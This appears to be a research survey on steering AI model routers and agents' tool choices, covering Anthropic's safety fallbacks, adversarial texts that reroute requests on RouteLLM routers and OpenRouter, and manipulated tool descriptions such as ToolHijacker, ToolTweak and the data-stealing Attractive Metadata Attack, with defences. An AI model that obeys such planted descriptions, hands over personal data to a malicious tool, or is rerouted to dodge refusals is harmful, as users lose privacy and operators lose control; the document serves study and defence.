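Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with adjusted safeguards. According to Anthropic's help page, both versions of Fable now send flagged biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 5, and requests about offensive hacking to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 can take the biology requests because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 also falls back to Opus 4.8 for hacking requests.

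Claude's apps show a notice when the model changes and label the answer with the model that wrote it, which ChatGPT's safety router did not do. Users can also turn switching off. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or choose to send it to a weaker model.

Fallbacks still affect test scores. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), 23 of 267 Terminal-Bench tasks fell back to Opus 5 or Opus 4.8. Counting those tasks as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%. The difference is 16 tasks, so about 70% of those 23 tasks succeeded.

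Claude Opus 5.5 also has classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, its permitted fallback models are Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the same as for Fable 5 and 5.1. API customers can list the fallback models they accept, in order, or let Anthropic choose one based on the category of the refusal. Anthropic's model listing does not show these default choices, so customers who accept them learn from the response which model answered.

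That response contains most of a selection record. As Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains, it names the model that answered and lists every attempt. A marker shows where one model's output ends and another's begins, and gives the category of the refusal if there is one. The response doesn't include the classifier's version, so after the August update, which reached some cloud platforms later than others, a company could only guess from the date whether the old or the new biology classifier had flagged a request.

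### Was the rerouting silent?

The charge of silent rerouting conflates the June launch's hidden safeguard, which did not reroute anything, with its fallbacks, which rerouted requests but were disclosed from the first day. Anthropic's launch-day guide for developers described API fallbacks as "annotated so you can tell what happened". Anthropic promises the same for Opus 5.5 in its current documentation.

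A developer can still miss a fallback by reading only part of the record:

- **Later turns:** once a conversation has fallen back, the API may send later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those responses carry no fallback marker, because no model refused that turn. The model's name and the list of attempts still show what happened.
- **Streamed answers:** when a classifier interrupts an answer that is already arriving, the opening message has already named the original model. Software that records only that name will credit Fable 5 with text that Opus 4.8 finished.
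- **Error monitoring:** a refusal arrives as a successful response, so a dashboard that counts errors will show nothing.

These gaps are avoidable, and Anthropic documents all of them. A larger gap is that the disclosure goes to the developer, who doesn't have to pass it on to users. If the insurance company's assistant ran on Opus 5.5, the employee drafting a letter would know about a fallback only if the company chose to display it.

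Testers depend on the same disclosure. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, records which model served each answer when it uses Anthropic's fallbacks, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. This record doesn't independently prove which model ran. Detecting a substitution without trusting the provider requires other methods, such as statistical tests of the answers.

Outsiders are even less able to judge whether a fallback was a good choice. Anthropic withholds Fable's answer to a flagged request, so they can't compare it with the other model's answer. Only vetted users of a less restricted model could make that comparison. Outsiders can still measure false alarms by sending requests they know are harmless.

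Attackers may also be able to cause false alarms for other people. The classifiers check everything Claude reads, including files, search results and material from connected services, and Anthropic warns that text the user never typed can trigger a block. An attacker could therefore plant text about malware on a web page so that an agent reading it might fall back to a weaker model. In Claude's apps, the conversation would stay on that model until the user switched back.

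## Experiments that steer model routers

A model router usually picks a model based on the text of the request, so the user who writes the request can influence the choice. Since January 2025, researchers have shown that adding a short piece of text can send most requests to the expensive model on many routers, including some commercial ones. They have also steered requests to the cheap model, with less success.

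### How a router turns a request into a choice

Most of these experiments attack four open-source routers. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, trained them mainly on about 65,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. Each router estimates the probability that a strong model would beat a weak one on request $q$, and compares it with a threshold $\alpha$:

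$$R(q)=\begin{cases}\text{strong model} & \text{if } P(\text{strong wins}\mid q)\ge\alpha\\ \text{weak model} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A higher threshold saves money because fewer requests reach the strong model. The four routers differ in how they estimate the probability:

- Similarity ranking compares the request with past ones. It rates both models from the votes, much as chess federations rate players, but gives more weight to votes on similar requests. If the ratings are $\xi_s$ and $\xi_w$, the probability is $1/(1+e^{\xi_w-\xi_s})$. A near-identical past request counts ten times as much as an unrelated one.
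- Matrix factorization comes from recommendation systems. It learns a list of numbers for each model and combines it with a list describing the request, which gives a predicted quality $\delta(M,q)$ for each model's answer. The probability is $\sigma(\delta(s,q)-\delta(w,q))$, where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.
- The BERT classifier uses a small language model from 2018 to read the request and estimate the chances of a win for either model or a tie.
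- The fourth router is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, a larger language model. In the version that researchers later attacked, it grades from 1 to 5 how well the weak model would answer. The strong model's probability of winning is the chance of a grade below 4.

The routers can save a lot of money. With GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one, the best router closed half the quality gap between them on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, while sending 13% of requests to GPT-4. Random routing had to send about 50% to get the same result.

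### Control plane integrity

Shafran and colleagues define *control plane integrity* as the property that hostile requests cannot subvert the router's choices. To make this testable, they start from a policy, a statement about a series of choices that is either true or false. Their example is that at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $n$ requests goes to the strong model:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}(i_j=s)\le\varepsilon$$

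Here $i_j$ is the model chosen for request $j$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if that model is the strong one and 0 otherwise. An attack succeeds if it makes the statement false. An attacker who only wants to run up somebody's bill can send any requests. The task is harder for an attacker who wants good answers to particular questions, because the altered requests must still produce those answers. Such an attacker might be a customer of an app that charges less per request than the strong model costs because it expects the weak model to handle most requests.

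The example policy limits only the strong model's share, so an attack that sends hard requests to the weak model does not violate it. The definition allows stricter policies that depend on each request's content, but the operator would then need a way to recognise hard requests without relying on the router.

Enforcing the limit automatically would protect only the budget. If the operator's software raised the threshold whenever the strong model's share passed $\varepsilon$, attackers would use up that share and honest users with hard questions would get the weak model.

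### A threshold that failed without an attacker

Shafran and colleagues wanted each router to send half of all requests to the strong model, so they set the thresholds using 55,000 requests from Chatbot Arena. But when they applied those thresholds to MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), about 98% of requests went to the strong model. They had to recalibrate using 1,000 questions from each benchmark.

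Measurements in *RerouteGuard* help explain this. The table gives the threshold at which each router would send half of the requests to the strong model.

| Router | MT-Bench (open-ended) | MMLU (exam questions) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ranking | 0.221 | 0.224 | 0.229 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.160 | 0.245 | 0.262 |
| BERT classifier | 0.506 | 0.587 | 0.552 |
| Language model | 0.113 | 0.203 | 0.336 |

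The language-model router needs a threshold three times as high for mathematics as for open-ended questions. An operator who calibrated the threshold on conversation and then gained customers with mathematical work would overpay. A threshold calibrated on mathematics would probably send most conversation to the weak model, and this mistake is harder to notice because it would lower the operator's bill.

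The similarity router's scores barely change from one request to the next, so its thresholds are nearly identical and small errors send many requests to a different model. Even on MT-Bench, which resembles the Chatbot Arena data, it sent 81% of requests to the strong model instead of 50%.

Routers' scores are also less useful on unfamiliar questions. When Ong and colleagues trained their routers only on Chatbot Arena votes, the routers did about as well as random routing on MMLU and GSM8K. Adding some 1,500 MMLU questions, less than 2% of the training data, made all four routers clearly better than random on MMLU. A possible reason, given in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), is that many routers go largely by a request's category. In 82% to 91% of Bhatti and Vaddina's tests on unfamiliar categories of harm, the safety router sent every request to the model an operator would have chosen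 in advance.

### One text that raises every score

Shafran and colleagues found that stating in plain words that a request was complex did not steer the router well, so they searched for a better text by trial and error. Their program started with a short row of identical tokens, the word fragments that language models read. It repeatedly swapped one token for random alternatives and kept the version the router scored highest. The result was gibberish that the router scored as a difficult request.

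Shafran and colleagues ran the search on an empty request, then put the same text in front of every question. They made ten such texts for each router, with thresholds meant to send half of the requests to the strong model. To keep costs down, they mostly used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, as the strong model and a compressed Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. The table shows how many of the requests first sent to the weak model went to the strong model when the text was added.

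| Questions | Similarity ranking | Matrix factorization | BERT classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| MMLU | 90% | 78% | 100% | 95% |
| GSM8K | 98% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

No request moved from the strong model to the weak one, so an attacker could add the text to every request without guessing which ones the router would otherwise have sent to the weak model.

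The models themselves mostly ignored the gibberish and answered the question. In a smaller test with GPT-4 as the strong model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62–68% to 85–90%, depending on the router. When the two models were about equally good, the attack raised the cost without improving the answers.

The score increase needed to redirect a request depends on the router. When *RerouteGuard* repeated this attack on GSM8K, the text raised the matrix-factorization router's probability by an average of 87 percentage points. It raised the similarity router's by only 1.6 points, but that moved 90% of the weak model's requests to the strong model because so many scores were just below the threshold.

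A selection record would show nothing wrong with these choices, because the model was eligible, the router was the right version, and the score was above the threshold. *VeriRouter* (2026) uses the term "control-plane integrity" for a cryptographic proof that a router applied its selection rule correctly. A request containing text that steers the router could also pass this check.

### Attacking a router from outside

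Commercial routers don't expose their scores, so an attacker can't directly search for a text that steers them. But a text made for one router often works on another. When Shafran and colleagues tested every pairing of the four open-source routers on MMLU, the success rate ranged from 16% to 82%.

The researchers then tried all 40 texts on commercial routers, using MT-Bench questions. Unify had been sending 49% of requests to GPT-4o. With the added text, 79% to 91% of the remaining requests went there too, and the average cost rose by a factor of 1.7. NotDiamond already sent 82% of requests to GPT-4o, and the texts moved only 15% to 21% of the rest. OpenRouter had sent nearly everything to the cheaper Llama-3-70b. Nine of the 40 texts moved every request to GPT-4o, which made the questions more than eight times as expensive, and the other 31 had no effect.

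A fourth service, Martian, was supposed to choose from a list of models that the customer supplied, but in November 2024 it appeared to send everything to one model whatever the list contained. Its responses did not name the model, so the researchers inferred this from identical answers under different lists. They reported the apparent bug to Martian and left the service out of the experiment.

Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Rome Attack*, made the attack from outside more reliable by learning from the router's visible choices. They sent the target router 120 ordinary questions, for $0.98 on OpenRouter, and recorded which model it picked for each. They then trained a stand-in to make the same choices by blending several open-source routers with a small new one. If the target was one of the open-source routers, they left it out of the blend. They could see all of the stand-in's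 workings, so they used it to search for a text of at most 30 tokens, which they then added to requests for the real router.

The attack raised the share of requests that OpenRouter sent to its strong models from 27% to 74%, averaged over six sets of questions. Cost per token rose by a factor of 2.7 to 2.9 on the two sets where the researchers measured it. By then the strong models included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The average gain is uncertain because OpenRouter's choices without the attack varied greatly between runs on three of the six sets. The evidence is clearer on RouterArena, a set of varied questions, where the share was a steady 25% without the attack and 93% with it.

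The attack also worked on most of the open-source routers. It raised the matrix-factorization router's average from 56% to 95%. Against P2L, a newer router that ranks models for each prompt, it achieved only 67% to 74%, and a stock phrase asking for step-by-step reasoning worked equally well.

ChatGPT's GPT-5 router did not show which model it chose, so Tang and colleagues added text made for OpenRouter to their prompts and looked for indirect signs that the choice had changed. On 50 questions, the answers looked more like those of the reasoning model, and an AI judge preferred them 64% of the time. Random choices would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 15. The added text might also have changed the style of the answers without changing which model wrote them.

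This attack depends on the router disclosing which model it chose, which customers need to know to check their bills and confirm that the model is on their permitted list. In a simulation by Bhatti and Vaddina, an attacker could also use this information to choose wording that lowered GPT-5.4's rate of recognising planted instructions by 19.6 percentage points. The other models tested showed no such drop.

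Hiding the model's name would make both attacks harder, but it would not have protected Unify, because Shafran and colleagues made their texts without querying that router. It would also deprive customers of their main evidence of what they had bought, which Martian's customers already lacked.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

*RerouteGuard* distinguishes three aims of an attack. *Cost escalation* sends easy requests to the expensive model, *quality hijacking* sends hard requests to the weak one, and *safety bypass* sends harmful requests to a model that is less likely to refuse them. Weaker models often refuse less reliably, so rerouting requests to one can also weaken a system's refusals.

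The experiments used the same four routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral as the weak one. This table gives success rates on GSM8K for an attacker who can see the router's scores, as in Shafran and colleagues' method.

| Router | Cost escalation | Quality hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity ranking | 90% | 71% |
| Matrix factorization | 99% | 95% |
| BERT classifier | 99% | 74% |
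| Language model | 86% | 10% |

Strange text tends to make a request look harder, which helps attacks that aim for the strong model (cost escalation) and hinders those that aim for the weak one (quality hijacking). On the language-model router, some attempts to send requests to the weak model instead raised the strong model's share. The paper's average success rate of more than 80% describes cost escalation at best. On GSM8K, the average across all the attack methods and routers tested is 80% for cost escalation and 47% for quality hijacking.

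When quality hijacking works, it can greatly reduce accuracy. With the matrix-factorization router, accuracy fell from 38% to 15%, close to the weak model's score of 14%.

It's less clear who would carry out such an attack. *RerouteGuard* assumes an attacker who intercepts other people's requests and adds text to them, but that attacker could alter the question or the answer directly. More plausibly, an outsider could write a web page or document that an application adds to the prompt, without intercepting anything. Shafran and colleagues leave indirect attacks to future work.

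### Filters and detectors

Gibberish should be easy to filter out. Shafran and colleagues measured each request's *perplexity*, or how hard its text is for a language model to predict. For one gibberish text on the similarity router, a simple perplexity cut-off caught 97% of the altered requests and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones.

They then changed the search to reward texts with ordinary perplexity as well as high router scores. The same cut-off now caught none of the altered requests. Results for other texts varied, but on MMLU and MT-Bench the filter did little better than guessing. The attack also succeeded less often, at rates between 51% and 100% depending on the router and the questions.

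Other defences also have drawbacks. Rewriting every request with a language model would remove odd text, but it adds an expensive step and may distort the question. An operator could watch for users whose requests reach the strong model unusually often, but some people ask hard questions, and an attacker can open new accounts. Having several routers vote doesn't help. In *RerouteGuard*'s tests, texts that worked against one router also worked against the others, and at least 99% of attacks got past a vote of all four.

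*RerouteGuard* proposes a detector that compares each new request with four ordinary ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons indicate a mismatch. The detector is trained on pairs of requests, some ordinary and some with attack texts, to tell whether the two belong to the same group. Checking a request takes about nine milliseconds. A version that judged each request alone flagged more than 85% of ordinary MMLU and GSM8K questions as attacks.

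The detector classified more than 99% of test requests correctly. The paper gives the average false positive rate as under 2.5% in its introduction but under 4% in its conclusion. The detector wrongly flagged about 4% of genuinely complex requests, the kind the strong model is meant to handle.

The researchers tested the detector against attackers who adapt to it. Attackers who could see the router's scores and the detector's results searched for texts that would steer the router without being detected, but never succeeded. Attackers with full access to the workings of both systems succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, compared with 86% to 99% without the detector.

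The zero is limited evidence that the detector works, because the search used a single fixed balance between fooling the router and fooling the detector. A different balance might have worked. The researchers also did not adapt their third kind of attack, which uses natural-sounding text, although an attacker could try many such texts until one got through. Tang and colleagues did not try their later attack on this detector. The only defence they tested, which breaks up the added text with spaces, made little difference.

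Even a good detector may not be worth using against cost escalation alone. Suppose a service handles a million requests of 1,000 tokens each, and 1% of them carry an attack. At the prices Ong and colleagues used in 2024, $24.70 per million tokens for GPT-4 and $0.24 for Mixtral, the attacks would add at most about $245 to the operator's costs. A detector with a 2.5% false-positive rate would block nearly 25,000 legitimate requests, or about 100 for every dollar saved. Sending flagged requests to the weak model, as Codex has done with suspected hacking, would be gentler than blocking them.

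*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) suggests basing the choice on information that the application controls, such as the type of task or the customer's account level. The insurance company's software could label a request as a claims letter and send every such request to the strong model. An attacker could then no longer influence the choice by rewording the request. The operator would save less, though, because the strong model would also handle the easy claims letters.

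The same paper warns that attackers could also influence a router's future choices if its operator retrains it on live traffic, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's router. A detector that checks one request at a time might miss this, because each request could look harmless.

### Older routers and current ones

Ong and colleagues built the four routers used in most of these experiments in 2024, around a 2023 version of GPT-4. *RouteJudge* (2026), a platform for comparing routers, lists two of them alongside many newer designs, some of which work quite differently. A cascade, which Shafran and colleagues did not test, sends the question to a cheap model first and moves to a better one only if the answer looks inadequate, so text that merely makes the question look hard might have no effect.

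Their success rates therefore can't be applied to current products. The 2026 results on OpenRouter are better evidence because they come from a commercial service with much newer models, but they cover only that service. Tang and colleagues did not attack Microsoft's router, which they list among those that show customers which model they got.

Operators can see their router's scores, so they can easily measure their exposure by running the simpler search from 2025 and counting how many requests go to a different model. Customers could run the 2026 version on a router that shows which model it chose, although the provider's terms may forbid it.

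## Experiments that steer an agent's choice of tool

When an agent picks a tool, it reads the user's request and the tools' descriptions, which the sellers write. Experiments since 2025 show that a seller can win most of the requests for a task by rewriting a few sentences of its description, without improving the tool. Agents also favour some tools over equally good ones when nobody is trying to steer the choice.

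### A shortlist, then a choice

As with Anthropic's tool search, an agent with a large library usually picks a tool in two steps, because the definitions of all its tools can fill more than 50,000 tokens, according to Anthropic guidance cited in *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026). Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, give a formal account. A program called a retriever converts the request $q$ and the document $d$ describing each tool into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. From the library $D$, it keeps the $k$ tools whose documents are most similar to the request:

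$$D_k(q)=\underset{d\in D}{\text{Top-}k}\ \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_q(q),\,f_d(d)\big)$$

Here $f_q$ and $f_d$ do the conversions. The language model then reads the request and the $k$ documents and names one tool. The length of the shortlist affects how well the model chooses. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time when the system adjusted the shortlist's length to each request, and 87.1% when it always showed five tools.

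Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting applications to tools that independent developers publish. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) explain in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* that the model sees a tool's name, description and input fields, along with its server's name, but never the tool's code.

Suppose the insurance company's assistant needs to know how strong the wind was at a customer's house five weeks ago. The retriever shortlists three of the five tools in the assistant's library. The tools and scores are invented.

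| Tool | What the seller wrote | What the tool can do | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Checks how strong the wind was on the day of a storm, for insurance claims | Keeps records for seven days | 0.83 |
| B | Hourly wind and rain records for any postcode | Keeps records for ten years | 0.71 |
| C | Current weather for any city | Has no past records | 0.55 |
| D | Weather data | Keeps the most accurate records, for thirty years | 0.48 |
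| E | Converts currencies | Converts currencies | 0.12 |

The model never sees D, the best tool, because its seller described it in only two words. Among the other three, A's description fits the request most closely, so the model may well pick a tool that can't answer it. A's seller didn't lie, but left out a limit. Neither step uses the third column. *ProbeID* (2026) points out that a dishonest seller could also copy B's description word for word and get the same similarity score.

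A tool's description can affect every user whose agent has that tool in its library, whereas an attack on a model router affects only the requests that contain the added text.

### Selection that is skewed without an attacker

To measure bias among equally suitable tools, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, collected ten groups of five real tools that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather. They gave seven models 100 requests for each group and rotated the order of the tools. If $P_i$ is the share of requests that went to tool $i$ out of $K$, the bias is

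$$\delta=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i-\frac{1}{K}\right|$$

The bias score is the share of requests that would have to go to a different tool to make the split even. With five tools, it can range from 0 to 0.8. The models' average scores ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers also used the formula to measure bias towards positions in the list, and DeepSeek had the highest score, 0.50. When a model had no clear favourite among the tools, it tended to pick one near the top of the list.

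Most of the larger models favoured the same tools, so a seller who loses requests with one model will probably lose them with others. The best predictor of a tool's share was how closely its description matched the request, but the measured features together explained less than 40% of the variation. Training data may explain some of the rest. When the researchers trained a small Qwen model further on text about one language-detection tool, that tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. An agent's operator and the other sellers could not find such a cause by reading descriptions.

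The bias persists in newer models. In August and September 2026, Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, with reasoning off or at a minimum. When two tools for placing orders differed only in their names, all five models picked whichever came first at least 92% of the time, and Claude did so every time. Yet Wang (2026) found in *Advertising to Agents* that the same Claude model picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. An operator therefore can't measure a model's bias once and correct for it everywhere. Shuffling the list for each request is safer, though it only spreads the bias evenly across the tools.

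The label of a single input field can also affect which tool a model chooses. Li and colleagues gave the models pairs of email tools that differed only in their label for the recipient. The models chose a tool that used "recipient_id" over one that used "to" in only 1% to 10% of requests, but chose "receiver" over "to" in 35% to 51%. They may have taken "recipient_id" to mean an account number, since the gap disappeared when both tools explained the field in the same words. The researchers also found that real tools vary widely in their input fields, with 78 different sets among 169 published tools named send_email.

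When the user asked to copy somebody in on the email and only one tool had a field for that, all five models picked that tool every time, even when it was listed second. But when the capable tool also used the label "recipient_id", three of the models picked it only 53% to 67% of the time. In the remaining trials, they chose a tool that couldn't carry out the request.

### ToolHijacker: an attack on an unseen system

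Shi and colleagues designed ToolHijacker for an attacker who knows what kind of task to target but can't see or query the agent's tool library, retriever or model. The attacker adds a single tool document to the library, for example by publishing a tool on an open platform.

To write the document, the attacker builds a stand-in for the whole system, with practice requests, competing tools, a retriever and a language model. The description has two parts, one for retrieval and one for selection. The retrieval part summarises what the practice requests have in common, which makes it similar to almost any request for the task. For the selection part, one language model proposes several wordings, the stand-in model chooses between the attacker's tool and its competitors, and the wordings that win most often are kept. Another version uses the stand-in's internal workings to swap individual tokens.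 Both versions needed only five practice requests.

The researchers tested the attack on libraries of 199 and 9,650 tools, with seven tasks per library and 100 wordings of each task. The malicious tool reached the five-tool shortlist at least 95% of the time on average. The eight target models then chose it in 70% to 100% of trials, depending on the model, the library and the version of the attack. The version that proposes whole wordings succeeded against GPT-4o 96% of the time in the small library and 85% in the large one.

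A further test on one task, with GPT-4o, shows why the description needs both parts:

| Description | Reached the shortlist | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 100% | 99% |
| Retrieval part only | 100% | 5% |
| Selection part only | 65% | 63% |

When the tool reached the shortlist, the selection part of its description nearly always got the model to choose it. Cruder descriptions that just ordered the model to pick the tool succeeded at most 32% of the time, largely because the retriever seldom shortlisted them. A retriever therefore gives some protection against clumsy attacks. An operator who logs both the shortlist and the final choice can tell which step an attacker has influenced.

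### Attractive Metadata Attack: a useful tool that steals data

The malicious tool in *Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) helps with the user's task but also collects personal information. Its name, description and input fields are valid and look ordinary, and they contain no instructions for the agent.

A language model writes a batch of tool entries, and a simulated agent shows how often it would pick each one. The program scores an entry by

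$$V=p+\lambda\,(p-p_{\text{parent}})$$

where $p$ is the share of requests the entry wins, $p_{\text{parent}}$ is the share won by the entry it was adapted from, and $\lambda$ sets how much an improvement counts. The best entries become the parents of the next batch. An entry with a moderate share can survive if it did much better than its parent, which helps the search find promising directions.

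The researchers tested the attack in ten simulated workplaces, including finance and IT operations. The often-quoted success rate of 81% to 95% applies to attackers who know the agent's field and its available tools. Without that knowledge, results varied much more. The table also shows the effect of adding a rule to the agent's standing instructions to reject suspicious tools.

| Model | Attacker knows the field | With the added rule | Attacker does not know the field | With the added rule |
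|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6% | 89.0% | 83.1% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 90.4% | 76.6% | 57.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 94.5% | 94.5% | 39.0% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 77.1% | 23.1% | 11.2% |

When the attacker knew the field, the three open models still completed at least 97% of their tasks, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything. Each agent held eleven pieces of personal information, such as a name and phone number, and was told not to disclose them, but it handed over nearly all of them whenever it picked the malicious tool. Connecting the tools through MCP lowered the attack's success rates somewhat, but an attacker who knew the field still succeeded 81% to 88% of the time.

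Most of the attack's success came from persuasive writing on the right subject, and the elaborate search contributed less than these figures suggest. For comparison, the researchers asked a language model to write an attractive tool entry without any rounds of testing. Those entries won 72% to 90% of the time when the attacker knew the field, and the search added another 4 to 12 percentage points.

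### ToolTweak: a competitor who watches the sales figures

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) considers a legitimate seller who wants more customers. The seller can read competitors' descriptions, a sample of requests and statistics on how often agents choose each tool. Over ten rounds, a language model rewrites the name and description of the seller's tool, using changes in the tool's share of selections to guide further revisions.

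The experiment covered ten tasks with five suitable tools each, so an even split would give every tool 20% of the selections. The researchers compared ToolTweak with adding a fixed passage of praise to the description, whatever the tool. The table gives the promoted tool's average share.

| Model | Original text | ToolTweak | Fixed praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20% | 82% | 69% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19% | 74% | 76% |
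| Grok 3 Mini | 20% | 51% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19% | 49% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20% | 46% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 34% | 38% |

The fixed praise did better on five of the six models, even though ToolTweak had a slight advantage because its figures are the best of its ten rounds. ToolTweak's descriptions may be harder to spot, because its instructions ask for realistic text that could evade defences. Names also mattered. In one test, two tools that were identical except for a "1" or "2" at the end of their names received very different shares of the selections.

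Gemini, acting as the attacker, occasionally copied a competing tool's name when its rewrites failed. This didn't work because the interface rejected duplicate names.

### Which defences helped

| Defence | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to ignore instructions in outside text (StruQ and SecAlign) | ToolHijacker | The attack still succeeded 87% to nearly 100% of the time |
| Checking whether the text distracts a model from a simple task | ToolHijacker | Caught none of 28 malicious documents |
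| Flagging text that is hard to predict | ToolHijacker | Caught 1 of 28 |
| Flagging any short stretch that is hard to predict | ToolHijacker | Caught 6 of 28 |
| Rewriting the user's request | Attractive Metadata Attack | Changed success by about 5 points at most, in either direction |
| Telling the agent to reject suspicious tools | Attractive Metadata Attack | Helped mainly when the attacker did not know the field |
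| Paraphrasing every description in neutral language | ToolTweak | Reduced the promoted tool's share on all six models |

Most of these defences look for something out of place, such as an order to the model or a string of gibberish, but the malicious descriptions read like ordinary ones. In the larger library, flagging short stretches of odd text caught only 2 of 14 malicious documents and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest tools, or about 290. Rewriting the user's request had little chance of working because the attack was in the tool's description.

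Paraphrasing did better because it changes the text without having to recognise an attack. The fixed praise lost most of its effect, and the promoted tool's share fell from 38–89% to 20–38%. ToolTweak kept more of its gains, at 27–63%, possibly because the defence did not change the tools' names. When the attacker could practise against the paraphrasing, the range rose to 34–68%.

Sneh and colleagues also examined whether ToolTweak's descriptions were harder to predict than the originals. In the two sets they checked, the manipulated text was slightly easier to predict on average, so a filter based on predictability alone would have had to penalise clear writing to catch it. The manipulated descriptions were also much longer. A filter that combined length with predictability might tell the two apart, though an attacker who knew about it could presumably write shorter descriptions.

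### Where marketing ends

Sellers have good reasons to improve their tool descriptions, and some improvements, such as the usage examples that MCP's guidance recommends, help agents. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two identical tools and edited the description of one. Adding examples raised its use to 1.1 times the other tool's with GPT-4.1 and 1.6 times with Qwen2.5-7B. Adding a claim that the tool was the best and that agents should use it whenever possible raised its use to more than seven times the other tool's with both models. Combining several edits brought the ratio above eleven.

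The assertive sentence steered even o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The model correctly used the tool with that sentence in 87% of cases and the unedited tool in none.

You can't tell marketing from manipulation by the seller's method. ToolTweak's loop of rewriting a description and checking how often agents pick the tool closely resembles the testing that online shops do every day. Checking descriptions for false claims doesn't distinguish the two either, because most praise is too vague to be false. A marketplace could at least ban descriptions that tell the agent what to do, since an order to use a tool gives no information about it, but that rule would still allow ordinary praise.

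Wang tested ordinary praise for tools on two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Adding four kinds of praise at once (superlatives, popularity, endorsements and promises of happy users) raised a tool's share of selections by about 43 percentage points. Adding a checkable fact about the tool, such as the resolution of its forecasts, raised it no more than a single superlative did.

When two tools are equally good, praise mainly determines who gets paid. It harms the user when it leads the model to choose a tool that can't handle the request. Praise never led either model to choose a tool that lacked the right region or language, but it did lead both to choose tools whose limits were too small for the task. It raised the share of choices that went to such tools from 16% to 51% for GPT-5.4-nano and from 0% to 21% for GPT-5.4-mini. In one test, the task involved a 300 MB file and one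 tool could handle only 5 MB. GPT-5.4-nano chose that tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it.

This suggests that a marketplace could screen tool descriptions without guessing sellers' motives. It could test each new description on tasks the tool can't do and reject wording that makes agents choose the tool anyway. The test would miss a tool like the one in the Attractive Metadata Attack, which does its job but also steals data.

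Sellers are unlikely to stop adding praise on their own. Wang describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller gains by adding praise whatever the others do, but if everyone adds it, the shares return to where they started. For a two-tool marketplace used by GPT-5.4-nano, Wang calculates that adding praise benefits a seller unless it costs the equivalent of more than 92% of the traffic the seller would get under an even split, and a few sentences cost almost nothing.

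Changes to the marketplace worked better than warnings to the agent. When Wang moved limits from the prose of the tool listings into separate fields and removed the sales text, GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices on tasks with numeric limits rose from 49% to 88%. In a smaller exploratory test, a "Sponsored" label reduced the promoted tool's share of choices by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of five models, while a warning in the agent's instructions affected only one model. Someone would still have to check that sellers fill in the separate fields truthfully.

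### Judging tools by what they do

Faghih and colleagues argue that making models less sensitive to wording can't fully solve the problem, because nothing ensures that a tool's description matches its behaviour. They propose giving agents a record of how each tool has performed for others, collected by a trusted third party or a decentralised system. Such a record would soon have shown that tool A in the invented library fails on older dates. But new tools would start without a record, and sellers could try to fake good reports.

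*ProbeID* tests the tools directly by sending every candidate the same inputs, then chooses among them by comparing their replies with trusted answers recorded earlier. Copying another tool's description doesn't help a tool that behaves differently. But the tool in the Attractive Metadata Attack might pass, since it could return correct answers while keeping the user's data. Some tools are also hard to probe safely. For example, testing a payment tool may move real money.

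*TRUSTDESC* (2026) replaces the seller's description of a tool with one generated by a language model. In one experiment, agents chose between an original tool and a copy with weakened security. The best result reported came with descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.5, when agents picked the weakened copy 32.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from chance.

In a simpler method, Blankenstein and colleagues had a small model list the tools that could handle a request, then picked one at random instead of ranking them. Of the tools listed, 99.6% were suitable, but the lists left out about 11% of the suitable tools. If one of five suitable tools is malicious, a random choice limits it to about 20% of requests, compared with the 82% that ToolTweak reached on DeepSeek. The best tool also gets only 20%, and a seller could gain a larger share by publishing the same tool under several names.

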